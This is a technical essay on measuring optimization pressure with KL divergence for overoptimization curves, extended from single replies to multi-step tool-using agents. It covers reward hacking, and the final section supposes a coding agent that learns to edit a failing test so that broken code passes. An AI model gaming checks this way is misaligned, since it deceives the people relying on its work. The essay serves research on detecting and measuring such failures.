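# Replacing KL divergence as the measure of optimization pressure in multi-step agent training

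## What does the standard overoptimization curve measure?

Overoptimization is a failure of machine-learning training in which a model keeps improving on the score that training optimizes while getting worse at what its designers want. Researchers usually plot true performance against some measure of how hard training has pushed the model, and the curve rises to a peak and then falls. The horizontal axis gets less attention than the vertical one, although any claim that one system goes wrong sooner than another is a claim about distances along it. For language models, the horizontal axis is usually the square root of KL divergence. Researchers settled on this measure while studying models that give one reply to one prompt, but many models now work as agents that use tools and take dozens or hundreds of steps.

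A *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or action. The *initial policy* is the model before the training in question. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is an *episode*. Its *trajectory* consists of the model's tokens, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and what the tools return. When a chatbot answers a single question, the trajectory is just the reply.

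Designers can rarely specify what they want in a form that a computer can check, so they train on a substitute score, called the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is a score that represents what the designers actually want, and it is not used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic method for training chatbots, the proxy reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human judgments to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Its predictions never match people's preferences perfectly. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which gold reward falls as proxy reward rises.

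Overoptimization differs from overfitting. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same metric. An overoptimized model improves on the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy was an inaccurate measure from the start. Lambert's examples include long, confident replies that score well without helping anyone, and the repetition of rare tokens that trigger a quirk in the reward model. The repetition is *reward hacking* in the strict sense, which means getting proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy without doing the intended task.

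### How far a policy has moved

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a process has pushed a policy towards higher proxy reward. It has no natural unit, but Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence provides one by measuring how far the trained policy has moved from the initial policy. For each behaviour, the probability under the trained policy is divided by the probability under the initial policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the behaviours that the trained policy produces. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural.

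The arithmetic is easiest when an attempt has only two outcomes, success and failure. If the success rate was p before training and is q afterwards, the two-outcome KL is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose training raises a policy's success rate from 10% to 50%. The first term is 0.5 × log 5, or 0.80, and the second is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or −0.29, so the KL is 0.51 nats. If the policy starts at 0.1% and reaches the same 50%, the KL is 2.76 nats. KL therefore depends on both the starting and final success rates. At 100% success the formula reduces to log(1/p), which is 2.3 nats for the policy that started at 10% and 6.9 nats for the one that started at 0.1%. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this limiting case to explain why KL might count as a measure of "how much optimization we have done": if someone keeps sampling until a reply lands in a chosen set, the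 KL is minus the log of the chance that a single sample lands in that set.

Pressure does not require training. In *best-of-n* sampling, one draws n attempts from a policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it on summaries as an alternative to reinforcement learning, and gave the formula for its KL that everyone has used since:

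KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation ranks all possible replies by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. A single draw from the initial policy is uniform on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The log of the ratio between the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is only an upper bound when there are ties or when a single reply carries much of the probability. The formula gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. Each further doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching large KL values would take impractically many draws.

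### The experiment behind the curve

The standard curve comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They wanted to measure gold reward at many points during optimization, but human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

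One of their sample questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the reply with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top reply was a sentence about a tornado stirring up winds full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top reply was about potholes and scored well with both models. Scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

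For the horizontal axis Gao and colleagues took d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the initial policy. They set the gold reward R to zero at the start and fitted one formula to each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Roughly, a governs how quickly gold reward rises at first, and b governs how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, if the formula holds that far. The reinforcement learning formula fails at d = 0, where its slope is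 infinite. The team acknowledge this, but the finite-slope forms they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

These curves are fitted, but the best-of-n formula also correctly predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. The team chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Other results also suggested that KL was a good choice of axis. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and for reinforcement learning a single value of *a* worked for all proxy sizes. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL. Many training recipes subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. When the team varied the strength of this penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy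 had reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Within one method, in this setting, the KL was therefore enough to locate a policy on the curve.

### Why the square root

Plotting reward against the square root of KL goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which found nearly straight lines during training, roughly parallel for models of different sizes. The paper explains this by considering small changes to the policy. KL is zero at the initial policy and positive in every direction away from it, so it grows with the square of a small change. Nobody had optimized the initial policy for reward, so reward is unlikely to be at a minimum or maximum there, and it grows in proportion to the change. For small changes, the gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of KL.

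The two-outcome example shows this. Raising a 10% success rate to 11% takes 0.00054 nats of KL, and raising it to 12% takes 0.00210, nearly four times as much for twice the gain. The square root of the KL doubles with the gain, from 0.023 to 0.046.

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the straight line might be a ceiling on reward at a given KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a bound of that form, provided that the rewards of the initial policy's replies have thin tails, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, showed that the largest possible gain is exactly the strength of the KL penalty multiplied by the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL from the trained policy to the initial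 one plus the KL in the other direction. They present this as a refutation of the square-root rule. That seems a little strong, because their expression reduces to the square root for normally distributed rewards and disagrees with it only for other distributions. But their result does mean that the square root is an approximation that holds only under certain conditions, even for single replies and a perfect reward.

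Plotting the scores against the square root of the KL divergence makes the proxy score nearly a straight line, so readers can see the gold score diverge from it. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy curve still bent slightly, and they could not fit it satisfactorily.

### The warning that came with it

Gao and colleagues did not present KL as a general measure of optimization pressure. They ran best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same kind of proxies and found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL to produce the same rise, and the same later fall, in true reward. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the initial policy, since it can only pick among replies that policy already gives, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy repeatedly, with each change building on the last. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly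 with the square of the number of training steps, as it would if every step moved the policy the same distance in the same direction.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that KL is "an inadequate metric for quantity of (over)optimization". They still defend its use within a single method, because the trends there are clean, but say it "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". They add two reasons that do not depend on their data. First, a policy can move in directions unrelated to reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold score. A switch from British to American spelling would be an example. Second, a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. In the version published in 2023, they hedge the first reason (such movements "may exist") and direct the criticism at the square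 root of KL, but they leave the wording against comparing algorithms unchanged.

On a shared KL axis, reinforcement learning looks safer than best-of-n sampling because its curve peaks later and declines more slowly. Much of that difference arises because the two methods gain different amounts of proxy reward for the same KL. Gao and colleagues also plotted the results against the proxy score itself, and the two methods look much more alike on that axis.

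The mismatch is large in ordinary training runs. In the summarization work that OpenAI describes, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL. Bai and colleagues report that KL in their runs typically stayed below 100. By the best-of-n formula, a run that ended at 50 nats would correspond to picking the best of about 10^22 replies to every prompt. A few thousand training steps can't plausibly amount to a search on that scale, so most of that KL must have come from something other than efficient selection for reward.

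Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the gap seen in 2022 remains with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. On a summarization task and a safety task, they compared best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, against two reinforcement learning algorithms, using their exact limit as the reference line. The two were PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Gao and colleagues had used, and the newer GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which grades each attempt against others at the same prompt. At every KL value tested, best-of-n lay on or near the limit and both reinforcement learning algorithms stayed well below it, although the team had searched widely for good settings and reported the best run of each. The models were small by current standards, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the exact size of the gap may not carry over to larger ones. Its direction agrees with what Gao and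 colleagues saw.

### Extensions since 2022

Researchers soon applied the curve to other training methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Because these methods have no proxy score to plot, they used GPT-4's verdicts on summaries in place of gold reward. The hump appeared again, and in the runs with the loosest KL limits, performance peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The formula d(a − b·log d) fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data favour using the square root of KL but don't settle which of the two 2022 formulas is right.

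What nobody had pinned down was how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied an answer in September 2026. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

The argument treats optimization as selection from a set of possible replies. Each reply has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of all replies is relevant. The initial policy selects among the relevant replies independently of reward, and the optimized policy selects using the comparisons. Two separate limits then apply.

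One bound comes from KL, through a standard inequality of information theory: the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t reduces this bound to σ√(2K), which is the same square-root law derived in a different way.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others. So at best the policy finds the top reply among the roughly 2pM relevant replies in the data. The best of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which caps the gain at σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain is bounded by the lower of the two limits.

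Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. Their method compares every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) replies, which reveals their order. For each prompt, it then draws about e^K of the relevant replies at random and keeps the best. This moves the policy by at most K nats and reaches the ceiling up to a constant factor. In practice, K should grow in step with log(pM), so 500 times as many comparisons justify only about 6 more nats.

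The theory gives a ceiling that rises and then flattens but never declines. In the construction that attains this ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so extra KL never lowers gold reward. The decline in the 2022 curve requires a worse proxy, one that is confidently wrong about some replies.

For the experiments they updated the 2022 design. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and M ran from 600 to 300,000. For each M they searched for the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M did practically as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than the root when labels were noisy.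 With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, the root fit better by a statistically significant margin. The evidence is therefore strong that more data help only logarithmically, but weaker for the exact shape of the relationship. Their case is also helped by the law holding when its assumptions were broken, since gold rewards were skewed rather than normal in four prompts they examined closely.

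All of this work concerns single replies. The prompts were opening messages of conversations with a chatbot, and each reply had at most 1,024 tokens. The team also trained no policy. They selected among ready-made replies with best-of-n, or reweighted them by a formula that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, and they name policy training as a next step. Their paper calls log n − (n − 1)/n the "conventional optimization-pressure coordinate", which fairly describes how the field treats it, although the people who introduced the curve had said four years earlier what it should not be used for.

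### Four tests for any horizontal axis

An agent that fixes a software bug over two hundred tool calls is very different from a model that answers a riddle. Whether the square root of the KL divergence, or any other quantity, can measure optimization pressure for such agents depends on four questions.

1. Is it comparable between optimization methods? Equal values on the axis should mean equal pressure whether the policy got there by best-of-n, by PPO or by some later algorithm. KL fails this already for single replies, on the evidence of Gao and colleagues and of Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

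2. Is it comparable between short and long tasks? Anyone who wants to know whether complex environments are riskier must put a 50-token answer and a 50,000-token agent run on one axis. The experiments described so far cannot say whether KL allows this, since every one of them scored single replies. There is some reason for concern. For a whole trajectory, the log-ratio inside the KL is a sum over tokens, and *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in reasoning models, points out that the variance of this sum grows with the length of the trajectory.

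3. Is it independent of the result it should explain? If the axis were built out of gold reward, then a statement such as "gold reward falls under high pressure" would be partly true by definition. KL does well here. Computing it takes the probabilities that two policies give to the same text, and neither reward enters into it.

4. Can it be measured in a real training run? A measure that needs a gold reward model, or thousands of extra samples per prompt, is of little use outside a laboratory study. KL is cheap by comparison, and people do record it. Lambert reports that researchers watch it closely, partly because a very large value can point to a bug, and *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, logs the token-level KL from a fixed reference policy as a record of accumulated deviation. The habit is not universal. *DAPO* (2025), a widely known open recipe for training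 reasoning models, drops the KL penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. A team that does this can still compute the number, but it has to keep a frozen copy of the initial model running for that purpose alone.

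## What happens to KL divergence when an agent takes many steps and calls tools?

An agent's trajectory contains text that the model did not write, such as search results, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that text. KL divergence compares the probability of a trajectory under two policies, and that probability depends on the unknown chance that a search engine returns a particular page. We can still calculate the divergence if the tools' probabilities are the same under both policies, because they then cancel. The resulting KL divergence is a sum over the model's own tokens, which is why long tasks produce such large values.

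### From one reply to a whole trajectory

Suppose the model generates the tokens a₁, …, a_T during one attempt, counting the tokens of its tool calls, and the tools return the responses o₁, …, o_K. Let h_t be everything in the context just before token a_t: the task, the model's earlier tokens and the tool responses so far. Let g_k be the context just before response o_k. Under a policy π, the probability of the whole trajectory τ is a product of model terms and tool terms:

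P_π(τ) = [π(a₁|h₁) × … × π(a_T|h_T)] × [env(o₁|g₁) × … × env(o_K|g_K)]

Here env(o|g) is the probability that the environment gives response o in context g. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the trajectory the same way, into the model's turns and the environment's transitions.

For the initial policy π₀, only the model terms change. Divide the trajectory's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the initial one, and every env term cancels. The logarithm then turns the remaining product into a sum:

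log [P_π(τ) / P_π₀(τ)] = Σ_t log [π(a_t|h_t) / π₀(a_t|h_t)]

Trajectory KL is the average of this sum over the trajectories that the trained policy produces. In any fixed context, the average log-ratio over possible next tokens is just the KL between the two policies' next-token distributions. So

trajectory KL = average over π's trajectories of Σ_t KL(π(·|h_t) ‖ π₀(·|h_t)).

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this result, usually called the chain rule for KL, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states it as a lemma for ordinary text. Tools only add text to the contexts. The trajectories come from the trained policy, so the sum covers the situations the trained agent reaches, including ones the initial policy would hardly ever reach. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that KL in the opposite direction has the same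 form but sums over the situations the other policy reaches.

Tool results still affect the trajectory KL because they influence how often the agent reaches later decisions. For example, consider an agent that first decides whether to search. The initial policy searches half the time and the trained policy 90% of the time, which contributes 0.37 nats. The search finds a useful page with probability 0.7. Given a useful page, the initial policy quotes it 60% of the time and the trained policy 80%, a KL divergence of 0.092 nats. The trained agent faces that decision with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the decision adds 0.058 nats. If the policies agree everywhere else, the trajectory KL is 0.43 nats.

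The search engine's 0.7 does not appear inside a logarithm, but it affects how often the agent reaches the second decision. If the engine always found a useful page, the KL between the same two policies would be 0.45 nats. Trajectory KL therefore depends on the environment as well as the policies, even when the tool terms cancel.

### When the tool terms do not cancel

The cancellation requires the tools to respond the same way to both policies, given the same history. This holds if both policies run in the same fixed sandbox. It fails if the trained agent uses today's web and its predecessor used last month's, or if the trained agent has a better search tool. Trajectory KL then includes an extra term for the difference between the tools, and it becomes infinite if the new tool can return something the old one never could.

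A less obvious problem is that changing an agent's *scaffold* can change its policy even when the weights stay the same. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that writes the model's prompts, shows it the state of the task and executes its tool calls. The same weights produce different probabilities when given different text, so the policy consists of the weights and the scaffold together.

In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) tested how the format of a page description affects a small model they had trained on simple web tasks. They reversed the order of the fields but kept the contents, available actions and rewards the same, so the best decision in every situation did not change. The model's most probable action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the menu of actions as a list made almost no difference to the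 success rate (86.0%). The usual KL calculation compares both policies on the same text, so it would give exactly zero here because the weights had not changed.

Less artificial changes matter too. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, varied how the software passes earlier turns back to the model. On a standard tool-calling benchmark, using the model's own chat format scored about 6 to 8% higher than pasting the whole history into one user message. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt helped one model about as much as reinforcement learning typically does. If a team revises the prompt halfway through a project but reports KL only for the change in weights, it may leave out a change as large as the one it measured.

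Sometimes the scaffold changes as part of training. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of instructions for the agent, discards the weak ones and has a language model write replacements while the weights are still changing. If both policies are given the current instruction, the KL leaves out the new instruction's effect on behavior. If each policy is given its own instruction, the KL includes that effect, so it no longer measures only the effect of training the weights.

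Long tasks also overflow the model's context window, so many scaffolds shorten or summarise the history. The cancellation still holds if the same rule applies to both policies. A separate, frozen summarising model counts as another tool. If the agent writes the summary itself, the summary's tokens are model tokens and belong in the sum, along with the model tokens they replaced. Code that scores only the final context window will miss the replaced tokens.

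Turning summarisation on between two KL measurements means that the policies read different contexts. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, trains one agent with a compressed view of past observations and a control agent without compression. The two runs otherwise use the same recipe, but their initial policies differ as soon as compression removes something, so their KL values are measured from different baselines.

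### Sum or average

Trajectory KL is a sum with one term per model token. Many people instead use *per-token KL*, which is trajectory KL divided by the number of tokens the model generated. For replies of similar length, the choice only changes the units, but when lengths differ, a long task can have a higher trajectory KL than a short one and still have a lower per-token KL.

If training adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence at every token, a 200-token reply has a trajectory KL of 2 nats and a 20,000-token agent run has 200. If training instead adds 2 nats at a single decision and leaves every other token's probabilities unchanged, the trajectory KL is 2 nats at either length.

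| What training changed | Measure | 200-token reply | 20,000-token agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, by 0.01 nats | sum | 2 | 200 |
| Every token, by 0.01 nats | average | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One decision, by 2 nats | sum | 2 | 2 |
| One decision, by 2 nats | average | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If the drift is spread evenly, the summed KL is a hundred times larger for the long run than for the short one (ten times on the square-root axis), even though the model's writing style has changed no more. If training changed one crucial decision, the average KL is a hundred times smaller for the long run, even though that decision changed just as much. Real training presumably does some of both, and we can't distinguish the two effects using either the sum or the average.

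The agent's 200 nats are far outside the range of the original experiments. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve ended at about 10 nats, and Bai and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs usually stayed below 100. Someone who located the agent on the 2022 curve would conclude that it had passed the peak long ago, even though it had drifted by only a hundredth of a nat per token over a long task.

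The sum is a true KL divergence, so results such as the σ√(2K) ceiling on reward gain apply to it but not to the average. At 200 nats, however, that ceiling is 20 standard deviations, which is too high to constrain a pass-or-fail reward that can't rise by more than 1 anyway.

Li and colleagues found the same difficulty in a different calculation. Training algorithms estimate the effect of an update from attempts that a slightly different policy generated, and the classical bound on the error of that estimate grows with the square of the attempt's length. If the policies differ by at most 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is about 1 for 100 tokens and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, although rewards only range from 0 to 1. The best of the tighter bounds they derive is still about 4 to 8 in their examples.

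Some engineers prefer the average because it ignores length. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards attempts whose policy has drifted too far from the current one, and it measures drift by the mean over the trajectory, which keeps the same scale at every length. Its thresholds run from 0.001 to 0.01 nats per token, with 0.05 as a general default. This is sensible for a filter, but a 20,000-token attempt could pass the strictest of these thresholds with 20 nats of accumulated drift, over a gap of only a few updates.

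Average KL per token depends on which tokens are counted and how they are averaged. If tool responses make up 80% of a trajectory, dividing by all its tokens gives a fifth of the value obtained by dividing by only the model's tokens. Suppose one attempt has 100 tokens at 0.05 nats per token and another has 9,900 tokens at 0.01. Averaging within each attempt first gives 0.03, while pooling all the tokens gives 0.0104. The gap between these two results grows as attempts vary more in length, and papers seldom say which kind of average they plot. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, notes that its trajectories vary substantially in length and applies the same averaging to its KL term as to the rest of its loss.

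### Training changes the length too

This matters within a single run mainly because the length of an agent's trajectories changes during training. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Under GRPO, the model stopped calling the tool within roughly 200 training steps, but under their own method it was still making 3.25 calls per attempt at step 600. In one of their tests on mathematics, averaging the loss over pooled tokens made responses grow until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. With their full recipe, another model's responses got shorter over thousands of updates.

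Some designers deliberately try to influence how long an attempt runs. *Marathoner* (2026), a training recipe for very long tasks, adds a bonus for useful operations late in an attempt. *Long-MDR* penalises repeated searches, as well as idling or looping in unsuccessful attempts.

The sum and the average can therefore move in opposite directions during one run. Suppose an agent writes 4,000 tokens per attempt at step 100, with an average KL of 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 40 nats. By step 300 it has stopped making most of its tool calls and writes 1,500 tokens per attempt, at an average of 0.02 nats per token, for a total of 30. The average has doubled while the sum has fallen by a quarter. If an agent instead learns to work longer, the sum can rise while the average falls. In both cases, we can't tell from these changes whether optimization pressure went up.

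The number of tool calls may affect KL divergence independently of length. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured how uncertain a model is about its next token and found that uncertainty jumps in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool responds, more so after web searches than after Python output. Two policies can diverge more easily when both are uncertain about the next token, so an agent that makes many tool calls probably accumulates KL faster than one that writes the same number of tokens without calling tools, though the paper measured uncertainty and not KL.

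### How agent-training recipes treat the KL term

Many of the agent-training papers of 2025 and 2026 start from GRPO, whose standard objective subtracts a KL penalty from the reward term. Dong and colleagues write the penalty as the divergence between two distributions over outputs, given the prompt and the available tools. The output may contain tool responses, so read literally, this is trajectory KL. Their GRPO formula averages the reward term over the tokens of each response and places the KL term outside that average. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) places the KL term inside the average. If the symbol means the whole-trajectory divergence in one recipe and a single token's divergence in the other, the same penalty coefficient differs in strength by a factor of the response length.

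Researchers agree more on how to handle tool responses. They usually *mask* these tokens, which means leaving them in the model's context but out of the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, includes the model's thoughts, tool calls and final answer in the loss, but not tool results or retrieved passages. *SimpleTIR* (2025) follows the same rule so that credit for the outcome goes only to tokens the model chose. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that without the mask the policy would learn to predict the rows the database returns.

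These reasons concern learning, but the derivation also requires masking. Without a mask, the code adds the log-ratio of the probabilities the two policies assign to the tool's text, which isn't part of trajectory KL and can be negative. If the trained model assigns each token of a 2,000-token web page a log-probability 0.01 nats lower than the other policy does, the unmasked sum drops by 20 nats because of text that neither policy wrote.

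Papers are less explicit about masking the KL term than about masking the reward term. *VAGEN* (2025), a recipe for agents that work from images, explicitly computes the KL penalty token by token over the agent's actions. Zhou and colleagues apply the mask to the reward term in their formula but don't expand the KL term, so the formula alone doesn't show which tokens the KL covers.

Other recipes drop the penalty. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation* defines a KL divergence between whole-trajectory distributions but sets its weight to zero, citing recent practice. Hu and colleagues use no reference model, and Liu, Qian and colleagues write their objective without a KL term. *Marathoner*, however, still has a KL coefficient and a reference model for very long tasks.

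Even when a recipe keeps a KL term, that term may not measure the distance from the initial policy, which is what the overoptimization curve uses. *Screenshots or Tools?* applies a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, relative to the policy that generated the current batch of attempts. This restrains each update but doesn't measure the total distance from the initial policy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes another recipe, ProRL, that periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one, so the measured KL returns to zero at every reset.

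Adding up the KL from each segment doesn't reliably give the policy's KL from the original model. In a calculation about repeated rounds of training, Gao and colleagues assumed that the square root of KL adds up from round to round, because KL in their runs had grown roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under that assumption, four segments of 5 nats each leave the policy 80 nats from its starting point, rather than 20. The total would be smaller if the segments moved the policy in different directions, so it has to be measured by comparing the policy with the original model.

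### Estimating KL from samples

To compute a token's KL exactly, one needs both policies' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. Most training code uses only the token that the model actually generated. Let r be that token's probability under the initial policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. Three estimators are in common use, and their names come from a 2020 note by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 curve:

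- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose an agent chooses between two tokens, A and B, and training has raised the probability of A from 10% to 50%. The true KL is 0.51 nats, the same as for the success rates with those numbers.

| Estimator | If the model picks A | If the model picks B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| k2 | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| k3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

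k1 and k3 are unbiased, which means that they are right on average. k1 fluctuates more and can be negative, although KL itself never is. k2 is close to the truth only when the policies are close, and here it reads 44% too high. On this evidence k3 looks best, and GRPO uses it.

k3 can underestimate the KL when an agent has almost stopped calling a tool. Suppose the initial policy calls a tool 30% of the time at some point in the task, and training has cut this to once in 10,000 attempts. The true KL of that decision is 0.356 nats. Whenever the model doesn't call the tool, k1 gives 0.357 and k3 gives 0.057. On the rare call, k3 jumps to about 2,990, which brings its average up to the true KL. A sample of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no such call, and k3's estimate is then a sixth of the true value, with hardly any visible noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn in general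 terms that k3 can have severe bias or infinite variance when the tails of the two distributions differ. Hu and colleagues describe a GRPO run in which the agent stopped using its tools, and an accurate KL would be useful in such a case.

It also matters whether the code applies the estimator to each token or to the whole trajectory. The two are identical for k1, because logarithms add, but not for k3. If one sampled trajectory is 20 nats more likely under the initial policy, k3 for the whole trajectory is nearly 500 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this exponential instability for models that don't generate text token by token, and switches to k2 for its penalty. k2 would be even worse as a measurement, since it gives 20,000 for a trajectory with a log-ratio of 200.

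Plain k1 works better on long agent runs than its reputation suggests. When the policies differ only slightly at each token, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL. At 0.01 nats per token, a single 200-token reply gives a reading of 2 nats with a standard deviation of about 2, which is useless on its own. A single 20,000-token run gives 200 nats with a standard deviation of about 20, so the noise is larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the KL. Differences in length between attempts will usually add more scatter than the estimator does.

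Much of the recent debate about these estimators concerns their use as penalties, where the gradient matters rather than the value. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that k1 works correctly when deducted from the reward, but that its gradient averages to zero when it is a term in the loss, so it doesn't restrain the policy. In experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training collapsed when k3 was deducted from the reward but was stable when k3 was in the loss, even though its gradient is biased there. A team that only wants to measure how far its policy has moved can log k1, whichever estimator the penalty uses. The penalty coefficient is a poor guide to that distance, because two runs with the same coefficient may be restrained quite differently depending on the estimator and where it is applied.

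Stale samples cause problems for both measuring KL divergence and penalizing it. The estimators are unbiased only if the attempts come from the current policy, and large training systems often learn from attempts that are several updates old. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects k3 by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Li and colleagues describe a related mismatch that exists even without delay, because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. A discrepancy of 0.0001 nats at every token would add up to 2 nats over 20,000 tokens, before training had changed the model.

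### A footnote about WebGPT

One early hint that the overoptimization curve carries over to agents comes from a footnote in Gao and colleagues' plans for future work. They mention "visually similar results" on WebGPT, an OpenAI environment in which a language model answers questions by searching and browsing the web. They give no plot or KL values there, and they don't specify whether the results came from best-of-n, reinforcement learning or both. Taken at face value, the footnote suggests that gold reward also rises and then falls with KL on a browsing task. Putting browsing and single replies on one axis would also require knowing whether the peak came at a similar KL, and whether that KL was a sum over all the browsing steps.

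## Can a small KL divergence hide a large change in what the agent does?

Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. At one point it chooses between repairing the code and editing the test so that broken code passes. Before training it edits the test 1% of the time, and afterwards 99%. By the two-outcome formula, this change adds 0.99 × log 99 − 0.01 × log 99, or 4.5 nats, to the trajectory KL. If the attempt takes 20,000 tokens and training changed nothing else, the per-token KL is about 0.0002 nats. The even drift of 0.01 nats per token considered earlier would add 200 nats over the same attempt, which is 44 times as much. It would add that much even if it only made the agent's commentary a little wordier.

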